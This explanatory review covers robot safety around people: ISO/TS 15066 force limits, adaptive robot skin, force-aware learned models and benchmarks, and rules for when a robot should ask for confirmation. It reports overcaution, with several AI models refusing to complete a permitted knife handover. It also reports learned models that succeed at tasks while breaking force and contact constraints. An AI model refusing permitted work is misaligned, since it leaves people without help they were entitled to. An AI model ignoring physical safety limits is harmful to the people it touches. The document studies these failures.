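Benzi and colleagues simulated a KUKA arm moving past a person's chest and then the shoulders. The arm stayed within the energy cap for each region and at times moved faster than the ISO speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s. Later, it had to slow to below the speed limit to stay within the cap, because its posture and joint motion added energy. They conclude that the speed limit is usually too strict but cannot guarantee safety by itself.

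The comparison makes the speed limits seem stricter than they are. The speed limits correspond to the quasi-static forces of 140 and 210 N, while the energy caps of 1.6 and 2.5 J correspond to forces twice as high. Using the higher forces for both would double the speed limits.

The energy tank also doesn't limit clamping force. An arm pressing on a clamped hand hardly moves, so it spends almost no energy however hard it pushes. In this design, the controller also returns to the tank any energy that the arm loses on contact. The simulation tested only a switch from a strict energy cap to a looser one. A robot moving from the shoulders to the chest, where the cap is lower, would have to shed energy before reaching the chest, and Benzi and colleagues have yet to prove that such switches are safe.

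### Robot skin with adjustable sensitivity

A force sensor at the robot's wrist can't detect when the elbow hits someone. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, used a UR10e arm covered with 11 pads that detect contact through changes in their internal pressure. If every pad is always at its most sensitive setting, even a harmless touch interrupts the robot's work.

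They therefore wrote software that reset the sensitivity of each pad 25 times a second. It used ISO's collision formula to estimate how hard the part of the arm at each pad would hit someone at its current speed. The software gave a pad the most sensitive setting if the estimate was at least 280 N, a medium setting from 140 to 280 N, and the least sensitive one below 140 N. One version used ISO's fixed mass for the robot, and another calculated the effective mass from the arm's pose and direction.

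A volunteer holding a force-measuring device then let the robot hit it during a mock pick-and-place task. With the calculated mass, the robot reacted to about 35% of the contacts, while with the uniform, most sensitive setting it reacted to all of them. Using the calculated mass cut the average run time from 9.96 to 7.28 seconds when the robot stopped on contact, and from 9.98 to 5.97 seconds when it backed away. Most of this saving comes from the 5 seconds the researchers added for each collision the robot reacted to, which was their assumption about the delay in a real factory.

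Rustler and colleagues also compared predicted and measured forces. The formula predicted 276 to 293 N with ISO's mass and 82 to 242 N with the calculated mass, but the measured forces were 74 to 125 N. In the earlier collision tests on fixed sensors, the formula had often given too low a force. Here it gave too high a force because the device could recoil and the pads cushioned the impact. They conclude that guaranteeing safety still requires measurements on site.

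The robot's skin reacts too slowly to reduce the first peak of a hard impact. The software could read the pads only once every 33 milliseconds, but in ISO's model a UR10e reaches its peak force against a trapped hand in about 19 milliseconds. The padding can soften that first peak, but the robot's reaction can only shorten the contact that follows. The longest reaction took 0.29 seconds, although most of the slow reactions occurred when the estimated force was low.

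To make the skin's sensitivity adjustable, the researchers did not use the dedicated safety lines through which it normally stops the robot. They also chose the least restrictive setting of the robot's own safety system so that the skin would detect collisions first. In a factory, this setup would replace a dependable stop with ordinary software.

### What learned models do with force

Many general-purpose robots run on learned models called vision-language-action models, most of which command positions. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a model may keep commanding the same movement when the arm meets unexpected resistance. Images alone often can't reveal the problem, because a light grip and a crushing one may look almost the same.

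Since 2025, several research groups have given the models information about force. *ForceVLA* (2025) supplies the part of the model that generates movements with readings from a six-axis sensor, which measures pushes and twists in all three dimensions. It also introduces a dataset covering five tasks whose outcome depends on how the robot presses on something.

The images and text used to train these models contain no touch data, and adding a new type of input can damage what a model has already learned. *TAP-VLA* (2026) avoids this by drawing the sideways forces on the robot's touch sensors as arrows on the camera images. It succeeded in 78% of trials across four tasks, compared with under 50% for models that used only vision or combined touch and vision in other ways. *VisForce* (2026) draws the current force at the fingertips on one image and the force the task requires on another. *Tactile-Force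 Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation* (2026) instead uses more than 10 million touch readings, paired with measured forces, to train the part of the model that processes touch.

Other models predict force as well as sensing it. *FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts the robot's next movements and the forces they should produce, then corrects the movements if the measured forces differ. In tests on real robots, its reported average success rate was 36.25% higher than for vision-only models and 21.25% higher than for earlier models that used force. *UniTacVLA* (2026) predicts future touch signals and uses them to make quick corrections between slower commands. *FR-VLA* (2026) estimates from the images and instruction how strongly force readings should influence each movement. It had the highest average success rate in a comparison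 on five tasks and two types of robot.

These systems predict or aim for the force that suits the task, which may not be safe for a person. If a plug meets less resistance than expected, the robot may correct by pressing harder. The same correction could be dangerous if a sleeve has caught on someone's thumb.

A force signal can also help a robot complete its task without being an accurate measurement. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FD-VLA*, trained a model to infer a force signal without a force sensor during operation. To their surprise, the model performed tasks better with this signal than with direct sensor readings. This is useful for robots without force sensors, but checking a 140 N limit requires a force in newtons. Other models learn to control their force purely from the reward for completing a task. *FORTH* (2026) notes that the force they record is whatever was sufficient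 for the task.

A contact could exceed the limit even if a model accurately predicts force in newtons. Suppose the model predicts that a step will press on a hand with 100 N, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 N. The quasi-static limit of 140 N is then two standard deviations above the prediction, so about one such contact in 44 would exceed it.

### Success at a task does not mean safe contact

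Zhang and colleagues gave three learned models eight simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer and plugging in a charger, and counted a trial as a failure if the force exceeded 30 N three times in a row. The average success rate was 9.86%.

A second system can vary the arm's stiffness. About once a second, a general image-and-language model outputs a suggested stiffness for the current phase of the task. The learned robot model sends movement commands about three times a second, while a conventional impedance controller checks the force 1,000 times a second and reduces the stiffness if the force is too high. Adding this system raised the average success rate to 17.29%. Most of the protection comes from the impedance controller, since the other two parts are far too slow to respond to an impact.

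The controller never lowers the stiffness below a fifth of the suggested value, so a blocked arm keeps pushing with at least a fifth of the original force if its target stays the same. The 30 N cap was meant to protect objects and the robot rather than people. It is well below ISO's force limits for every body region, but it does not set a pressure limit. No people took part in the tests.

In a larger set of simulations, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can complete a task and still behave unsafely. It tested 24 models, including ones from Physical Intelligence, Nvidia and Xiaomi, on tabletop and kitchen tasks, and checked for up to eight kinds of violation, including excessive contact force, knocking into other objects and tilting a held object too far. Fifteen models completed more than 90% of the tabletop tasks, but 18 to 28% of their attempts were unsafe.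 In the kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of successful attempts included a violation.

Models that succeeded more often were not necessarily safer. In one group of kitchen tests, success rates ranged from 43.1% to 81.9% across models, but the share of safe attempts stayed between 49 and 52%.

These percentages don't measure how often a robot would hurt someone, because the scenes contained no people and many of the violations did not involve force. Fan and colleagues took their force ceiling of 200 N from ISO/TS 15066 as a rough substitute for a limit in the simulator. A squeeze of 190 N would pass their test but exceed the quasi-static limit for ten of the twelve body regions. The simulator also smooths out short impacts, so it may miss some of the highest forces.

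In tabletop attempts that exceeded a force ceiling, the longest violation typically lasted a single control step, and in the kitchen it lasted no more than 200 milliseconds. The force usually crossed the ceiling with little warning, so a robot that waits for the force to approach the ceiling before asking a person for help would often ask too late.

Training can reduce violations. Fan and colleagues raised one model's share of safe attempts from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% by training it to prefer safe successes to unsafe ones, but about one attempt in eleven was still unsafe.

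### Why a safety function has to be separate

Machine safety standards set a very different level of reliability. ISO 13849-1 assigns a performance level, from a to e, to the parts of control systems that perform safety functions. At level d, the average probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. The standard also defines categories of system structure. In category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, and the system must detect such faults where reasonably practicable. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 made category 3 with performance level d the default for the safety functions of industrial robots.

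A force-limiting function might meet this requirement by using two independent sensors and two processors that compare their results. If the results disagree, the robot stops. The function works the same way whatever task the robot is doing, and a mistake in the robot's plan can't switch it off.

Testing alone could hardly establish this level of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a system would have to run for about 3 million hours, or 340 years, without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the probability of such a failure from the failure rates of the components, the structure of the system and its ability to detect faults. They also follow strict procedures to prevent design errors in the software.

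A learned model doesn't fit this method well, because it can make a dangerous error even when every component is working properly. A second copy would protect against a broken processor, but both copies would make the same error given the same unfamiliar scene. EU rules allow learned safety functions, but only with the independent certification mentioned earlier.

The practical solution is to have the learned model choose the movement and a conventional system enforce the limit. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that deployments combine learned models with fixed speed and force limits and zones the robot may not enter. It also cites a training method that reduced a cumulative measure of safety violations by 83.6%. Such training can make the robot reach its limits less often, but the conventional system still has to enforce them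 when it does.

The drawback of this arrangement is that a conventional force limit provides no information about what the robot is touching. A limit of 65 N would be appropriate for contact with a face but might prevent the robot from opening a stiff drawer. If the robot raises the limit whenever its learned model identifies a drawer, safety again depends on the model being right. The alternative is to apply the strictest limit wherever a person might be within reach, which makes the robot slow and prevents it from doing some useful work.

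Limits on the arm's force can also fail to cover pinching by the robot's hand. If its fingers pinch a person's finger, the opposing forces largely cancel at the wrist sensor. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* found no standard that addresses the pinching and crushing hazards of hands with several fingers.

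## Can the limits decide which steps need confirmation?

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are not enough to determine which steps need confirmation. No published robot system appears to use them to decide when to ask a person, and a rule based on them works badly for everyday steps. A robot following such a rule would ask before wiping a table, but not before pulling a sleeve over a painful shoulder. The limits are more useful as maximums that the robot stays within automatically. To decide when to ask, the robot also has to consider what it is holding, whom it might touch and whether it could undo the step.

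### Asking when the robot is unsure

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave has a problem if there are two bowls on the counter, especially if one is metal. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use this example to introduce KnowNo, an early method for deciding when a robot should ask. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes several possible next steps, and the system adds the option "not listed here".
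2. The model gives each option a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The system discards every option whose score is below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to control how often a set of options leaves out the right answer. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios and labelled the correct step $y_i$ in each. If $f(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's confidence in that step, the score

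$$\kappa_i = 1 - f(x_i)_{y_i}$$

is high when the model had little confidence in the right answer. For a permitted failure rate $\epsilon$ and $N$ examples, the cut-off $\hat q$ is the score in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$, counting from the lowest. The system keeps every option with a confidence of at least $1 - \hat q$.

With 400 examples and a failure rate of 15%, this is the 341st score. (Ren and colleagues then adjust the failure rate slightly so that the guarantee holds for the particular examples they collected.) If that score is 0.7, the system keeps any option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, both remain, so the robot asks.

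In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences about which the model had only partial information. The researchers aimed for success in 75% of trials, and the robot achieved 74%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked for help on 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with the same planning success asked on 72% of steps and in every trial.

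Later research has tried to target the robot's questions better. *INSIGHT* (2025) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, using the uncertainty in each small piece of the model's output to predict when the robot needs help. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) points out that conformal prediction can leave too many options when the confidence scores are poor, so the robot asks too often. The paper's method separates uncertainty about what the person wants from uncertainty about what the robot's movement will do. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed, because a small early doubt can affect everything that follows.

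All of these methods measure the robot's uncertainty rather than the danger to the person. In the coat plan, the robot may be certain that the next step is to pull the sleeve over the arm, so it would have no reason to ask for confirmation, however much the man's shoulder hurts.

### Judging danger from the meaning of a scene

Other researchers test whether a model can use common sense to recognise danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced a set of test scenarios called ASIMOV, along with methods for generating written safety rules for robots.

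*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a rule about the robot's body. The scenarios are based on injury reports from American hospitals. The best models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in a written scenario more than 90% of the time, but correctly judged how a proposed action would affect the risk only 74% of the time. When they had to point to objects in an image that the robot could handle within its limits, they broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

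Jindal and colleagues name ISO/TS 15066 among the standards that inspired their list of rules. The list covers payload, gripper size, working area, heat and several other matters, but not how hard a robot may press on a person.

Newer tests address more directly when a robot should ask for confirmation. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions and whether it requests human intervention when uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. The new model can also stop the robot when someone comes too close, but distance rather than force triggers that stop.

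*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six recent models on four unsafe instructions. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to mutilate a human-shaped object in most trials. However, the test measures refusal, and for most steps that need confirmation, the robot should ask first rather than refuse.

### Fixed lists of actions

A designer can also list the actions that always need a check. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety system for robots controlled by a general AI model. The system has three checkpoints, which review the task, each proposed action, and operations that the robot may be unable to undo. The third checkpoint currently covers only opening the gripper and pouring.

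At each checkpoint, a fast AI model rather than a person reviews the camera images and scores the step's safety from 0 to 1. The first two checkpoints let a step through if it scores above 0.5, and the third if it scores above 0.3.

In 276 simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 11.2% without the checkpoints and in none with them. On a physical robot, it caused harm in two of 13 tasks without them and in none with them. If those 13 tasks were a random sample, seeing no harm would still be compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%. "Harm" also includes situations likely to cause harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The researchers did not assess contacts against force limits.

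A proposal from the company Wybe Labs sets rules for classes of task rather than single actions. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, would limit a robot's autonomy according to how closely it touches people. Physical assistance would always need live human supervision, and in clinical procedures the robot would be at most an instrument under a professional's continuous control. Each permission would cover one robot, one kind of task and one site.

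Under Eide and Holt's proposal, a robot in a care institution would have to work at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it is given more autonomy for tasks without physical contact. That allows one intervention in 400 hours. They acknowledge that they have not validated these figures by experiment, and the proposal has not yet passed peer review.

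### Has anyone used the limits as a trigger?

Several robots use the ISO limits while they work, but none of the published systems described so far uses them to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use them to set the robot's speed, and Rustler and colleagues use them to set the sensitivity of its skin. The controller in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* keeps contacts below force limits without human input.

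The nearest published example is Rafiq and colleagues' dressing robot, which may ask the wearer for help when the force exceeds 35 N. But that threshold was based on what people found comfortable, not on ISO's limits.

### A rule that uses the limits

A rule based on the limits could read as follows: the robot asks for confirmation if the worst plausible contact during a step would exceed the limit for any body region in reach. As a formula, the robot calculates

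$$R = \max_{b \in B}\ \max_{c \in C_b}\ \max\left(\frac{\hat F_c}{F_b},\ \frac{\hat p_c}{p_b}\right)$$

and asks if $R > 1$. Here $B$ is the set of body regions in reach, and $C_b$ is the set of plausible contacts with region $b$. $\hat F_c$ and $\hat p_c$ are the predicted force and peak pressure of a contact, and $F_b$ and $p_b$ are the limits for that region and type of contact. For the head, which has no transient limits, the robot would use the quasi-static ones.

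The terms "in reach" and "plausible" leave much of the formula open to interpretation. At the walking speed of 1.6 m/s that safety engineers assume, a person covers 8 m while the robot performs a five-second step. Strictly speaking, every part of everyone in an ordinary room is then in reach, including their faces, so the 65 N limit for the face would apply nearly all the time. A Franka arm that has to respect this limit everywhere may have to slow to 0.10 m/s, according to Zanella and colleagues' figures.

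A looser reading leaves out unlikely contacts, but someone then has to choose a probability cut-off, and one in a thousand would give a different rule from one in a million. ISO's limits don't provide a cut-off, because they apply to a contact once it happens, whatever its probability.

### Why the robot has to ask before it moves

A rule for which steps need confirmation has to use predicted force, because a person can't answer a confirmation request during an impact. The impact lasts less than half a second, and in ISO's model the force of a UR10e on a trapped hand peaks after about 19 milliseconds.

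Suppose a person needs five seconds to read a question, look at the robot and answer. An arm moving at 0.3 m/s travels 1.5 m in that time. If the robot waits to ask until its sensors register a force above the limit, it has already hit the person.

Letting a model that watches the scene decide doesn't remove the problem. Jindal and colleagues asked models to find the last moment in a video when a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average and came within half a second in only 56% of the videos. Later models may do better, but even an error of a tenth of a second is several times longer than the time contact force takes to reach its peak.

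In a slow contact, such as a snagged sleeve, the force may build up gradually enough for the robot to pause and ask for confirmation. But if the robot has clamped a hand, it should release the hand at once rather than wait for an answer.

For impacts, choosing which steps need confirmation depends on predicting the contact force accurately, but earlier tests found peak forces up to about 1.65 times the value from ISO's formula.

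### Six steps to test the rule

The table below applies the rule to six steps. The speeds, loads and contact forces are illustrative, not measured. The moving arm is a UR10e with an effective mass of 10.87 kg, and the impact forces are calculated with ISO's collision formula.

| Step | Worst plausible contact (illustrative) | Predicted force (N) | Force limit (N) | Does the robot ask? | Better response |
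|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table beside someone | arm at 0.5 m/s hits a hand trapped against a heavy object | 451 | 280 | yes | slow down without asking |
| Handing over a mug | 0.4 kg mug at 0.25 m/s bumps a free hand | 52 | 280 | no | ask only if the contents are hot |
| Handing over a knife | edge touches a hand | 5 | 280 | not on force, but yes on pressure | lay the knife on the table |
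| Pulling on a sleeve | sleeve pulls on the upper arm | 18 | 150 | no | ask whether the arm can move that way |
| Freeing a stuck drawer | drawer or gripper clamps fingers | 200 | 140 | yes | wait until the fingers are clear |
| Lifting a 70 kg adult | support pushes on the back | 343 | 210 | yes | ask, with a carer present |

The robot doesn't need to ask before wiping if it slows down. Rustler and colleagues chose 0.5 m/s for their experiments because it is a borderline speed, at which the predicted force exceeds the 280 N limit in some configurations even if the arm the robot hits can recoil. At 0.3 m/s, the predicted force on the trapped hand falls to 271 N. A 1.5 m wipe then takes five seconds instead of three, but that delay is better than interrupting someone's dinner. The person couldn't give a useful answer anyway, because they don't know where their hand will be three seconds later.

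The result for the mug depends on what counts as in reach. If the person is standing and takes the mug at waist height, the robot doesn't ask. If they are sitting back against a headrest with their face in reach, the worst case is the mug hitting a face that can't move back. The predicted force is then 230 N against a limit of 65 N, so the robot asks before handing over any mug. The contents of the mug don't affect the result in either case. Jindal and colleagues give a hot cup of coffee handed to a child as an example of a danger that a model should recognise, and no force limit would reveal it.

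A knife shows why the rule needs pressure as well as force. A touch of 5 N is less than 2% of the force limit. If the edge is 0.01 mm wide and touches 1 cm of skin, the contact area is 0.001 cm² and the average pressure is

$$p = \frac{5\ \text{N}}{0.001\ \text{cm}^2} = 5{,}000\ \text{N/cm}^2,$$

more than eight times the highest pressure limit for a hand. The robot would ask, provided it knew that the edge rather than the handle faced the person. But this stretches the limits beyond their purpose because, as Kirschner and colleagues note, they apply only to blunt contact. The controller in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* instead starts from separate energy limits for edges, wedges and sheets.

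A robot can also be too cautious with a knife. Zhu and colleagues asked a physical robot to hand a small silicone knife to a mannequin. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never completed the handover, with or without the checkpoints. In three runs with the checkpoints, the robot moved the knife far from the hand. The system's written policy suggests the more helpful solution of putting a sharp object down on a suitable surface nearby instead of passing it directly.

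Pulling on the sleeve is the clearest example of a step that needs confirmation even though it stays within the limits. The assumed force of 18 N is far below the limit but enough to force a stiff shoulder.

The robot is right to stop before it pulls on the stuck drawer, and here the limit supplies the reason. Even so, the calculation understates the danger. Suppose the arm's controller pulls like a spring with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m. At 200 N, this spring is stretched by 10 cm and has an energy of

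$$E = \frac{F^2}{2k} = \frac{200^2}{2 \times 2{,}000} = 10\ \text{J}.$$

If the drawer suddenly gives way, part of that energy makes the arm lurch. In ISO's model, a hand reaches its transient force limit when it absorbs 0.52 J. The worst contact may therefore come just after the drawer opens, and a robot that checks only its pulling force would not account for it.

Lifting a person also triggers a question, but for a poor reason. The force on the back depends on the person's weight, not on how dangerous the lift is. If a frail adult with brittle bones weighed 40 kg, each of the two supports would push with only 196 N. That is below the limits for both the back and the thighs, so the robot would lift this person without asking. It would ask only above a body weight of about 43 kg, which includes most sturdy adults.

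### Permission does not make a contact milder

Even if the robot predicts every force perfectly, getting someone's approval to exceed a limit doesn't make the contact safer. The robot will press just as hard as it would have without asking, and the tissue under the gripper can't withstand any more force than before.

Zhu and colleagues apply the same principle. Under their policy, a user's approval does not override a hard safety constraint, and in their experiments a reply that granted permission could not reverse a checkpoint's decision.

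People do agree to more force than the limits allow, as when they ask for a firm massage or to be lifted out of bed. A defender of the rule could point to these cases, but the limits were already a poor guide to such contact. It needs its own limits, and a general right to approve more force would also cover the case of the fingers in the drawer.

A better defence is that asking the person can change the step. If the robot asks for permission to pull with 200 N, most people will have no idea what that force would do to a finger. The robot can instead ask them to take their hand off the drawer, which would remove the danger. Once they do, it can check that the fingers are clear and pull as hard as the drawer requires.

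### Who gives the approval?

The person who confirms a step may not be the person the robot touches. In KnowNo, the robot asks whoever is helping it with the task. Under Eide and Holt's proposal, each site names a responsible person, who in a care home is unlikely to be the resident. At a dinner table, the host might approve the wiping, but the robot might touch a guest who is reaching for the salt.

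When contact is planned, the robot can often ask the person it will touch. Before it pulls a sleeve over a man's arm, for example, it can ask him, and his answer also gives or refuses consent. If he can't answer, a carer may have to decide for him, and the robot should then be more cautious, because the carer can't feel what he feels.

Asking for confirmation doesn't work for accidental contact, because the robot can't predict who will walk into its path or ask everyone who might. Nobody else can consent for a passer-by to a blow above the limit, so the robot has to prevent it.

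### Too many questions

Asking people to confirm every step is a poor policy because it leads to approval fatigue, the habit of saying yes without looking. Direct evidence from robots is scarce, though, and no published study appears to have measured how often people approve a robot's steps this way. Ren and colleagues assume that people always help faithfully, and they list this assumption as a limitation of their guarantee.

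The evidence is better on how many questions a robot might ask. KnowNo asked for help on 58% of steps in a test with deliberately incomplete instructions, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary use. A household robot that carried out 200 steps a day and asked at that rate would ask 116 questions, or one about every eight minutes over a 16-hour day. If one step in a thousand were dangerous, and the robot asked about every dangerous step, about one question in 580 would concern a dangerous step.

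Asking a person at every checkpoint could be even worse. Zhu and colleagues report that a task needed ten or more reviews. With their checkpoints in place, simulated tasks took about 249 seconds on average, so a human reviewer would have to answer a question roughly every 25 seconds. Their AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes. It judged the safety of whole tasks correctly 81% of the time in simulation and 67 to 73% of the time on the physical robot. GPT-6 Astra and the other capable models made up for many of these errors by refusing dangerous tasks themselves.

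How well confirmation protects people depends on two things, whether the robot asks about a dangerous step and whether the person considers the question properly:

$$\text{share of dangerous steps caught} = \text{share asked about} \times \text{share considered}.$$

Suppose one robot asks for confirmation on 95% of dangerous steps, but asks so often that its owner considers only 20% of the questions. The owner then considers 19% of the dangerous steps. Another robot asks about only 60% of dangerous steps, but its owner considers 80% of the questions, and so considers 48% of the dangerous steps. The more selective robot would be safer, although a test that counted only how many dangerous steps each robot asked about would rank it lower.

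One remedy is to ask once about a group of related steps. Before fetching the coat, the robot could ask the man whether he wants help and which arm moves more easily. But an early answer can go out of date, so he still needs a way to stop the robot later.

### Which threshold should prompt a question?

Uncertainty about the limits also affects which steps would trigger a request for confirmation. Suppose the robot predicts a sustained push of 100 N on a person's shoulder. It wouldn't ask for confirmation under ISO's limit of 210 N, but it would under the 70 N that Fraunhofer IFF recommends for the same contact.

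A natural reply is that the threshold for a question can be lower than the threshold for a refusal, since a false alarm costs only a few seconds of someone's attention. The six steps show what happens if the robot asks at a tenth of each force limit:

| Step | Predicted force (N) | Tenth of the limit (N) | Does the robot ask on force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping a table | 451 | 28 | yes |
| Handing over a mug | 52 | 28 | yes |
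| Handing over a knife | 5 | 28 | no |
| Pulling on a sleeve | 18 | 15 | yes |
| Freeing a stuck drawer | 200 | 14 | yes |
| Lifting a 70 kg adult | 343 | 21 | yes |

The robot now asks about the sleeve, but it also asks about every mug. The only step it carries out without asking is handing over the knife. Moving the threshold changes how many questions the robot asks much more than it improves the choice of questions. No threshold can sort the six steps properly, because force ranks them in the wrong order, with a cold mug above a knife.

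### Three ways to use the limits

| Use of the limits | What the robot does if a predicted contact is above the limit | What the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic ceiling | slows down, changes its path, waits or refuses | nothing | no protection from heat, blades or strained joints |
| Trigger for confirmation | asks, and goes ahead if the answer is yes | whether the robot may exceed the limit | needless questions, missed dangers and approval that can't prevent injury |
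| One input among several | keeps to the ceiling, and decides separately whether to ask | whether the robot may take steps that are risky or intimate for other reasons | the robot has to recognise tools, people and consequences |

The limits work best as an automatic ceiling. The ceiling is unambiguous, and a conventional controller can enforce it during the movement without interrupting anyone. It works well for wiping the table and for the stuck drawer, but applying limits for squeezing to a lift prevents useful work, so lifting needs its own limits.

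Using the limits to trigger confirmation adds little to this. The predicted force signals a real or avoidable problem in two cases, the wiping and the drawer, and the robot can solve both by slowing down or waiting. The remaining reason to ask would be for permission to exceed the limit, which is the permission a person is least able to give sensibly.

If force is one input among several, the robot could decide in this order:

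1. If the worst plausible contact would exceed the ceiling, the robot changes the step until it no longer does. If that is impossible, it leaves the step out.
2. If the step stays below the ceiling, the robot asks when it is holding something that can cut or burn, when it will move or hold part of a person's body, or when it could not undo a mistake.
3. Otherwise, it carries out the step without asking.

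With this procedure, the robot wipes the table slowly and hands over a cold mug without asking. It asks before it hands someone a hot drink, and it puts a knife on the table instead of handing it over. Before it pulls on the sleeve, it asks the man whether he can move his arm that way. His answer can give the robot permission, and it also gives the robot a fact about his shoulder that no camera or force sensor could supply.

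A force below the limit can still help the robot detect a problem if the robot compares it with what is normal for the task. In the preliminary dressing study by Hao and colleagues, the force rarely exceeded 8 N, so a pull of 18 N would be a good reason to stop and ask whether something has caught.

Parts of this approach already exist. Zhu and colleagues' policy covers blades, hot surfaces, medicines and allergies, and their third checkpoint reviews operations the robot may be unable to undo. Eide and Holt consider the kind of contact, the place and whether the robot keeps learning on site. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a layered design in which a model reasons about what a scene means and triggers lower-level safety systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed.

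The weak point is recognition, because a robot that mistakes a knife for a spoon won't ask for confirmation, and no force limit will correct the mistake. Developers don't yet vouch for such judgements where people's safety depends on them. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes the ability to stop when someone enters the robot's area as ongoing research, not a guaranteed safety-rated system. The company's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the documentation for a model that plans a robot's steps, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, which rules out much of the work in which a robot would most need to know when to ask.
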